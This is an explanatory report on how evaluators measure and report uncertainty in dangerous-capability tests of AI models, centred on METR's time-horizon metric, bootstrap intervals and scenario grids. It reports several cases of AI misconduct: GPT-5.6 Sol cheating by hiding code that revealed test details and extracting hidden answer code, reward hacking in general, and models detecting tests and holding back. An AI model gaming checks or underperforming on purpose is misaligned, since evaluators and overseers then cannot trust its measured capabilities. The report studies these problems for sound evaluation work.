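# Reporting uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations when the result depends on the assumptions

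## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and how it leads to a claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers often run them as agents, using software that lets them issue commands, write files and work towards a goal over many steps.

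Most of these tests concern cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, or autonomous AI research. For cyber attack, testers may place an agent in a simulated computer network and record how far it breaks in. For biology and chemistry, testers ask the model laboratory questions, or they have one group of people attempt a task with the model and another attempt it without. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift. For AI research, testers give the agent machine-learning engineering tasks, because a model that does them well could help build its successors faster.

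Developers test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and a few independent groups also run tests. The best known independent group is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the large AI companies. It publishes the code and data behind its main measure, the time horizon, and several outsiders have used them to redo the analysis under other assumptions.

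### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Companies write their thresholds into safety frameworks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025 and notes that most of this activity remains voluntary.

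OpenAI's framework has a level named High and a level above it named Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that Astra and Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cyber security and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, while only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models.

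Thresholds are usually written in words, and someone has to turn those words into something measurable. For example, the podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, paraphrases Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

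A developer can wait for evidence that a model has a dangerous capability before adding safeguards, or it can add them unless the evidence shows that the model lacks the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to build biological weapons. Under the second rule, an inconclusive result is enough to trigger safeguards, so the uncertainty in a measurement matters as much as its central estimate.

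### Tasks, elicitation and scoring

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The procedure below comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it tests new models.

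METR begins with a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, each with a result that a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its quality checks. METR could easily have chosen other fields, and the choice greatly affects the result. In a note for METR, one of the original study's main authors reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

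Evaluators then choose the prompts, tools, software and computing budget used to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of actions), and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six independent times on every task in a larger test set, capping the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Another scaffold or a higher cap would be just as defensible and might produce a better score. A failure under one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task at all, and weaker still if the model can tell it is being tested and holds back. Bengio and colleagues write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In the assessment that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported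 more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the program that checks their answers and get the score without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and human readers, and several reviewers then decide whether to re-score the suspect runs. An evaluator could count such a run as a failure, discard it, or accept the score on the grounds that finding the flaw took skill. A bigger choice is whether to rely on automatic checks or have people judge the work as a whole. When METR used human judgment instead of automatic checks, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

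### The success curve

The scored runs are a long list of successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. To turn the list into one figure, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task and p is the probability that the model succeeds at it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The fit yields two numbers, h and β. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The second, β, says how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Its meaning is easier to see if the same equation is put in terms of odds:

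p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β. If β is large, the model completes nearly every task shorter than h and almost none that are longer, whereas if β is small, its success rate declines gradually over a wide range of lengths.

The 80% horizon follows directly. A probability of 80% means odds of 4, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

t₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

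*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimates a 12-hour horizon (h) for Claude Opus 4.6. With an illustrative β of 0.6, a model with that horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 71 minutes (720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6)). On 40-hour tasks, it would still succeed about one time in three. With β = 1 and the same h, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

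These probabilities are averages over tasks, so a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks does not necessarily mean that the model has an even chance at each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The shape of the curve is itself an assumption. Its two parameters must describe success at every task length, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. If a model improves on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has become no worse at any task. The METR note favors a more flexible curve for the higher success rates, but says that the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026)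 fitted a flexible curve called a spline to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises close to linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Alternative analyses like this one change the estimated horizons.

### What the 95% interval means

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time of that note was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which estimates how much the figure might have differed with a different draw of tasks. In its simplest form, a computer picks tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until it has a new set as large as the original. It then fits the curve to the new set and records h. After thousands of repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the recorded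 values, and the interval is the range of the remaining values.

The "95%" is how often the method should succeed, assuming the suite is a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. If testers drew many such suites and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the horizon that the whole pool would give. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 lies between the two stated ends. The method also holds everything except the draw of tasks largely fixed, including the field, the scaffold and the shape of the curve, and it treats the human times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation and got intervals 14% wider.

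An evaluator also has to choose which figure to put in the headline. METR leads with the 50% horizon, partly because it is easier to estimate than one at high reliability. Someone concerned with work where a single error has serious consequences would reasonably ask for the 80% horizon, which in the worked example is a tenth as long. Whichever figure the evaluator chooses, the interval should be taken at face value. The METR note says its author had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

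### From a figure to a threshold

No evaluation score is an estimate of risk, and a time horizon does not show whether a model has reached a threshold like Anthropic's. According to the METR note, converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require knowing how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing the rest themselves. Measuring that takes much richer data, such as screen recordings.

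In 2026 METR examined more directly whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had, and invited METR to check. METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, as Rodriguez gives it, was that the pace had doubled, though any multiple from 1.3 to 3 was possible.

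The threshold is two years of progress in one, so it lies inside both ranges. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold looked already crossed. A more lenient reading counts only AI's share of the speed-up, which METR's best guess puts at about 80%. If one simply takes 80% of the extra progress, a pace of 2 becomes 1.8 and the company is just short of the threshold. The measurements don't show which reading is right, and the lenient one is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

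### The ceiling of METR's task suite

To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails, and METR has been running out of them. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. In March, METR warned that results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices (METR, 2026). It had just corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

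The next estimate, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report in The Decoder. That is very few for a bootstrap. When the 228 tasks are resampled individually, about one new set in eight contains two or fewer draws from those five, so very little data supports the upper end of the curve. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

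METR published an update with a newer set of tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, but a working week is well over 16 hours, so the notice from May describes the old suite and need not apply to the new one.

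Human completion times are hard to measure for longer tasks because paying several experts to spend weeks on each is expensive. Even in the original suite, most of the longer tasks had no measured human time, according to the METR note, and an error in a task's assumed length directly affects the estimated horizon. On open-ended work, Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers may therefore perform much worse on the parts of AI research that call for judgement.

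## Sampling error, rival models and different questions

Two analyses of the same AI model can disagree because the testers drew unusually easy or hard tasks, used a wrong number in their calculations, assumed the wrong kind of statistical model, or measured different things. More testing resolves only some of these disagreements, so an evaluator who reports a range of results should say where the range comes from.

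### Four reasons for a different result

Sampling uncertainty arises because testers observe only some tasks, attempts or people. METR's 95% intervals measure this uncertainty, and more data reduces it. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a number that the analysis needs but nobody knows exactly, such as the time a human takes to do each task in METR's suite. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A later analysis by METR suggests that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Paying more people to do the tasks would improve the estimates, but running the AI model on the tasks more often would not.

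Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which model form or assumption correctly describes the situation. For example, replacing METR's logistic curve with other reasonable curves changes the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. Repeating the existing tasks would mainly make the estimate from each curve more precise. METR would need very long tasks to find out which curve is right for them, and in March 2026 it had none over 30 hours. If people cannot agree on the right model or on how probable each one is, they face deep uncertainty.

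The last possibility is that the two analyses estimate different quantities. According to METR (2026), using the arithmetic mean of the human times for each task instead of the geometric mean would make the average about 25% longer. Both choices are valid, since the arithmetic mean is the average time people take, while the geometric mean is closer to a typical time when a few people take far longer than the others. The choice of people also changes the quantity being estimated. The best engineers at an AI company would finish sooner than METR's professionals, so the same AI model would have a shorter horizon when measured in their time, and both horizons could be correct.

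If more runs of the same test, or more tasks of the same kind, would shrink the gap between two results, the gap comes from sampling. If they wouldn't, but better knowledge of the world would show which result is right, the dispute is about a parameter or the structure of the analysis. If both results could be true at once, they have different target quantities, and gathering more evidence won't help anyone choose between them.

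### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts reward hacking and any strategy the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to check its work. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

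METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6's result, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

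All three figures come from the same runs, so a lucky draw of tasks cannot explain the gap. If METR had run Sol ten times as often, it would still have found a much longer horizon when it counted cheating as success than when it counted it as failure. Better knowledge of Sol would not remove the difference either, because 11.3 hours and over 270 hours are estimates of different things and could both be correct. The first is the length of task that Sol completes half the time by permitted means, given how readily it cheats. The second is the length of task that it passes half the time by any means.

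Which one matters depends on the danger. Someone who wants to know whether Sol could automate AI research should care mostly about success by permitted means, since real research seldom comes with a hidden answer to copy. For cyber attacks, finding and exploiting a flaw is much of the skill people worry about, so success by any means is more relevant. Even then, breaking a test environment may be far easier than breaking into a defended network.

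The result is harder to interpret if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. Suppose a model tries one task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding the five cheating attempts leaves two successes out of five, or 40%.

That 40% is a good estimate of how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat, provided the discarded attempts would otherwise have gone about as well as the rest. But a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the model look too capable. It may also take a shortcut on an attempt it could have finished honestly, in which case the estimate could be too low. Without knowing how the five discarded attempts would have gone, the evaluator can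 only say that the honest success rate is between 20% and 70%.

Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, and even the central estimate of 71 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. How Sol would perform if it could not cheat is still a factual question. METR could close the loopholes and run the long tasks again to see whether the assumption behind the 71 hours was reasonable.

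The uncertainty goes beyond the choice between permitted means and any means. METR's reviewers may have missed some cheating, which would tend to make the 11.3-hour figure too high. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. It considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge Sol's risk.

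### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A simple percentage of correct answers has the same ambiguity about the target quantity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

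An evaluator can estimate both with the same number, the share of answers that were correct, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model answers each one m times in independent runs. Let pᵢ be the probability that it answers question i correctly. The squared standard errors are then

benchmark accuracy: mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n·m)

generalized accuracy: variance of pᵢ / n + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n·m)

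Both formulas include a term for the model's inconsistency, since it may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The formula for generalized accuracy adds a term for the choice of questions, because another set might have been easier or harder. This extra term matters only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about questions outside the set.

In an illustrative example, a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so its accuracy is about 60%. The variance of pᵢ is 0.09 and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.15. The 95% interval is then about ±2.4 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and ±6.4 points for generalized accuracy. With unlimited runs, the interval for benchmark accuracy would shrink to zero, but the interval for generalized accuracy would still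 be ±5.9 points, and only more questions would narrow it further.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example of two tests with the same average but different uncertainty. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and runs, the formulas therefore give the table problems a narrower interval for benchmark accuracy and a wider one for generalized accuracy.

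The distinction also affects comparisons between AI models. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but the data do not show that it would be better on similar questions.

Dangerous-capability evaluations usually need generalized accuracy. A developer that gives a model 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses wants to know how the model would handle other problems in the same field. Benchmark accuracy would be enough if the questions covered everything of interest, such as every step of one specified procedure. METR's intervals for time horizons are generalized, because its bootstrap redraws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

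Generalized accuracy is only as well defined as the larger pool of questions it refers to. People write benchmark questions for a purpose rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible questions. According to METR's note on time horizons, the distribution behind its own suite is not very well defined. An interval for generalized accuracy may therefore be the right width for a pool of similar questions and still not apply to the problems a real attacker would face.

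Keller and colleagues also tested a way to narrow the intervals, using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The method assumes that question difficulty follows a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had less uncertainty. This gain depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. If the assumptions are wrong, the evaluator has reduced the reported sampling uncertainty but added structural uncertainty that the interval does not include.

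### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Elicitation can change the target quantity too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. It does not measure a dangerous capability, but it provides a clear example because its creator, ARC Prize, published results for one model under two sets of conditions in September 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the worst result with the Provider Adapter (96.7%) was far above the best with the Standard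 harness. A gap that large and consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

ARC Prize treats the scores as answers to separate questions. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. People caused confusion by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had made this comparison itself and says the correct comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

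Sol showed a gain like Astra's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

For a capability threshold, the more favourable conditions are usually the relevant ones. The Next Web notes that any developer can use the features in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who left such features out of a cyber-attack test would measure less capability than an ordinary customer could get from the model.

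### Does an evaluation need a theory of capability?

Some researchers think evaluators should define capability before they calculate uncertainty. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only if evaluators assume some connection between the two. Evaluators also need that assumption to decide which differences between results are noise and which are part of what they want to measure.

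They take several possible theories from the testing of people. The simplest is classical test theory, in which

observed score = true score + random error

Evaluators who report the percentage of correct answers usually assume, without saying so, that the error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. They also treat every question as equally informative.

In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the model and the question:

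probability of a correct answer = σ(aθ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same function as in METR's success curve. METR's curve is similar, but it measures difficulty by the logarithm of human working time, and its slope varies by model instead of by question.

A cognitive diagnostic model replaces the single ability with a list of skills and links each question to the skills it requires. In one version, an AI model needs all of those skills to answer correctly, and in another, any one is enough. The choice between versions could matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities. For example, if an AI model has mastered two of the three skills used in a cyber attack, its average across them would look fairly high, but it could not carry out the attack alone if all three are required.

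Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same data from seven open-source language models on eight tasks. One model had equal accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score on sarcasm because those questions were easier. Two skill-based theories also gave markedly different scores for social reasoning. One of them included world knowledge as a separate skill, so some wrong answers could count as missing knowledge instead of poor social reasoning.

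Jo and Wilson also explain how an interval can be narrow and misleading. Benchmark writers normally give each question a single wording, and the same team often writes all the questions. If a model copes badly with that team's style, its errors tend to lower the score and do not cancel out. Adding more questions in the same style then narrows the interval around a score that is too low. They propose testing several wordings of each question, although the way an evaluator generates those wordings is itself an assumption.

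To make such choices visible, they propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with four entries:

- what a higher score means
- whether the tasks have an underlying structure, such as a set of required skills
- which sources of variation the evaluator averages over and which it holds fixed
- whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would have to state in the first entry whether a longer horizon means more tasks completed using permitted methods or more tasks passed using any method. The third entry would cover the scaffold, the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

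Jo and Wilson consider two objections. Some engineers see no need for a theory because they use benchmarks as quick practical guides that only have to track progress roughly. They accept this use but reply that people often repeat the scores later as claims about safety or general ability. Other researchers care mainly about whether a test predicts real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters most in that case, but argue that a stated theory still helps people see what a benchmark is supposed to predict.

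Their claim is too strong if it means that no uncertainty calculation is possible without a theory of capability. An evaluator can calculate a valid interval for Keller and colleagues' benchmark accuracy by fixing the questions and conditions and repeating the runs. But a developer does need a theory to say whether a model could help with a real attack, because that goes beyond the fixed questions. The experiment also suggests that the theory matters more for capability thresholds than for rankings. Classical test theory and item response theory generally ranked the seven models in the same order, so a developer can often say which model is more capable under either theory. A threshold requires a judgement about how capable a model is, which depends more on what the score means.

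Sometimes nobody has defined the target quantity well enough for a right answer to exist. The METR note gives the example of a three-year time horizon, which could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's suite contained no tasks with back-and-forth between the AI and a person, so the data could not be used to choose between these meanings.

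### When the categories overlap

A critic could object that the line between a rival hypothesis and a different question is not sharp. METR's treatment of its public tasks is an example. About 15% of the tasks in its suite are public, so an AI model could have seen them in training and learned the answers, a problem known as contamination. METR recalculated the time horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

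If Claude Opus 4.6 had learned the answers to the public tasks in training, the estimate without those tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, corrects the original one. But the public tasks also differ from the private ones. They include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and most of the drop came from removing these. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 always failed. Removing the public tasks therefore removes a whole type of work at which the newer model is unusually good, so the new estimate is a time horizon for a different population of tasks.

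Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The METR analyst thought the high scores seemed legitimate and suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, sampling uncertainty is also part of the explanation, and a single gap can have three of the four causes at once.

The objection is correct that the label "private tasks only" does not show what the evaluator is trying to measure, but the evaluator can address this by stating the target quantity. If METR wants the horizon for a mix of work that includes machine-learning research, contamination is a rival hypothesis about whether the public tasks measure it fairly. METR could test this by writing new research problems of the same kind and keeping them private. If Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation for its results on the public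 tasks. If METR instead wants the horizon for the kinds of work in its private tasks, it should leave RE-Bench out whether or not the model had seen it.

This distinction determines whether an average makes sense. Suppose an evaluator wants the horizon for the full mix of work and thinks there is a 30% chance of contamination. If the evaluator accepts 7.2 hours as the right figure with contamination and 12 hours without it, the weighted average is about 10.6 hours (0.3 × 7.2 + 0.7 × 12). The weights are the probabilities of the two hypotheses, and the average is the evaluator's expected value for one quantity. Whether the 30% is well founded is a separate question.

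Sol's horizon is estimated at 11.3 hours by permitted means and 270 hours by any means. These estimates answer different questions and may both be correct, so an evaluator cannot weight them by the probability that each is the true answer. Averaging them gives about 141 hours, which is not an estimate of either horizon.

A similar-looking calculation is legitimate. In the illustrative task above, the model succeeded 20% of the time by permitted means and 70% by any means. If cheating would go unnoticed in a tenth of real cases and count as failure in the rest, the model would be credited with success about 25% of the time (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%). The weights here are how common each situation is, not how likely each answer is to be true, and the 25% is the answer to a third question, which the evaluator would have to state. Without such a question, the evaluator should report the two results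 separately, each with its own interval.

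## Scenario grids

When several analyses estimate the same quantity and nobody can show which is right, an evaluator can publish all of them in a scenario grid, a table that shows the result under every combination of a few stated assumptions. Each cell holds the result of one specification, meaning one complete set of analysis choices. Readers can look up the cell that matches their own assumptions and see how much the result depends on each assumption.

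### How to build a grid

The evaluator first lists the contestable choices, such as the shape of the success curve, and for each one keeps the options that an informed person could defend before seeing any results. Often more than one option qualifies. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to such analyses for several disciplines, observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory.

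A scenario grid should include only defensible options, which rules out known errors. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, a penalty on steep success curves that had made every curve slightly too flat. Aigazine gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours before the correction, and afterwards it was 11 hours 59 minutes. A report can cite the old figure to explain why the estimate changed, but shouldn't include it in the grid.

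The evaluator then removes self-contradictory combinations. If a choice changes the target quantity, the evaluator needs a separate grid for each quantity. For example, METR would need one grid for GPT-5.6 Sol's success by permitted means and another for its success by any means.

Next, the evaluator computes every remaining combination. Four curves, two sets of tasks and two treatments of task length make 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, and trying three scaffolds as well would make 48. A new curve takes almost no extra computation because it reuses the existing runs, but a new scaffold requires running the model on the whole suite again. Evaluators will therefore be tempted to vary only the choices that need no new runs. If there are too many combinations to compute, they can compute a random sample. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions this option in its own recipe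 for this kind of analysis.

Finally, the evaluator marks the reference cell, which holds the result of the standard method, so that readers can compare the grid with earlier reports. The evaluator should choose this cell before computing the others, to avoid picking whichever result looks best.

### Sixteen estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published enough results to fill a 16-cell grid for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon METR had measured. It reported the eight cells that include a correction for errors in task length, and the percentage by which the correction changed each one. Readers can calculate the other eight, uncorrected values from these figures. For example, one corrected horizon is 7 hours 4 minutes (424 minutes), which is 37% lower than the uncorrected horizon, so the uncorrected horizon was about 424 / 0.63 = 673 minutes, or 11 hours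 13 minutes.

The six table cells marked ≈ come only from this arithmetic and could be off by about six minutes because METR rounded the percentages. As a check, the arithmetic gives 11 h 56 min and 7 h 12 min for the other two uncorrected values, which METR stated directly as 11 h 59 min and 7 h 11 min.

| Success curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, uncorrected | Private tasks, corrected |
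|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min (reference) | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | ≈ 11 h 13 min | 7 h 04 min | ≈ 6 h 58 min | 5 h 09 min |
| Logistic with fixed slope | ≈ 8 h 21 min | 7 h 51 min | ≈ 5 h 46 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | ≈ 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | ≈ 7 h 27 min | 5 h 13 min |

The 50% horizon ranges from 11 hours 59 minutes, METR's headline figure, to 5 hours 9 minutes. All 15 alternatives are below the headline.

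The rows use different assumptions about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's standard logistic curve gives each AI model its own slope, β. The version with a reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, so even a trivial task has at least a 0.5% chance of failure. METR chose that number loosely, based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The fixed-slope version uses one β for all AI models and lets only the horizon differ. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failure as an event that can happen at any point during a task, so a longer task gives the model more chances to fail.

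These alternatives matter because AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. METR fits its curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. This method heavily penalizes a curve for failures it treats as almost impossible, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve.

As a demonstration, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

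The formula for the success curve explains this result. The horizons imply a β of about 0.6 for the real data and 0.95 for the altered data, so the curve for the real data is flatter. On a one-minute task, the flatter curve predicts a failure about once in 50 attempts and the steeper one about once in 400, so the flatter curve fits better if the model sometimes fails at trivial tasks. The curves cross at tasks of about five and a half hours, where both predict success roughly 60% of the time. On longer tasks the flatter curve is higher, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR had no tasks over 30 hours, and failures on such tasks might have pulled the flatter curve down.

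Results on long tasks can also distort the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about METR's method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. But its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and the curve was fitted to those failures too.

The choice between all tasks and private tasks concerns contamination, discussed in the previous section. Readers who think contamination is a real possibility can treat the private-task columns as alternative estimates of the same quantity as the all-task columns, while for other readers they are results for a different mix of tasks.

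### Correcting for errors in task length

The correction deals with errors in the recorded length of each task. Measured times are only a little more reliable than researchers' estimates. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. The longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, so a model that completes a "20-hour" task may have done one that usually takes ten hours. This tends to inflate the 50% horizon of the strongest models.

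Nobody can remove the errors from the data, but METR can add more and observe what happens. It used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It first estimated how large the existing errors are. It then added random errors of the same kind, with λ times the existing variance, and fitted the success curve again. It did this 200 times at each value of λ and fitted an exponential trend to the results:

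horizon with added error / observed horizon = exp(b·λ)

Here b measures how quickly the horizon grows as the errors increase. At λ = 0 there is no added error and the ratio is 1. At λ = 1, the added errors have as much variance as the original ones. Error-free data would correspond to λ = −1, which METR cannot simulate, so it extends the trend backwards:

corrected horizon = observed horizon × exp(−b)

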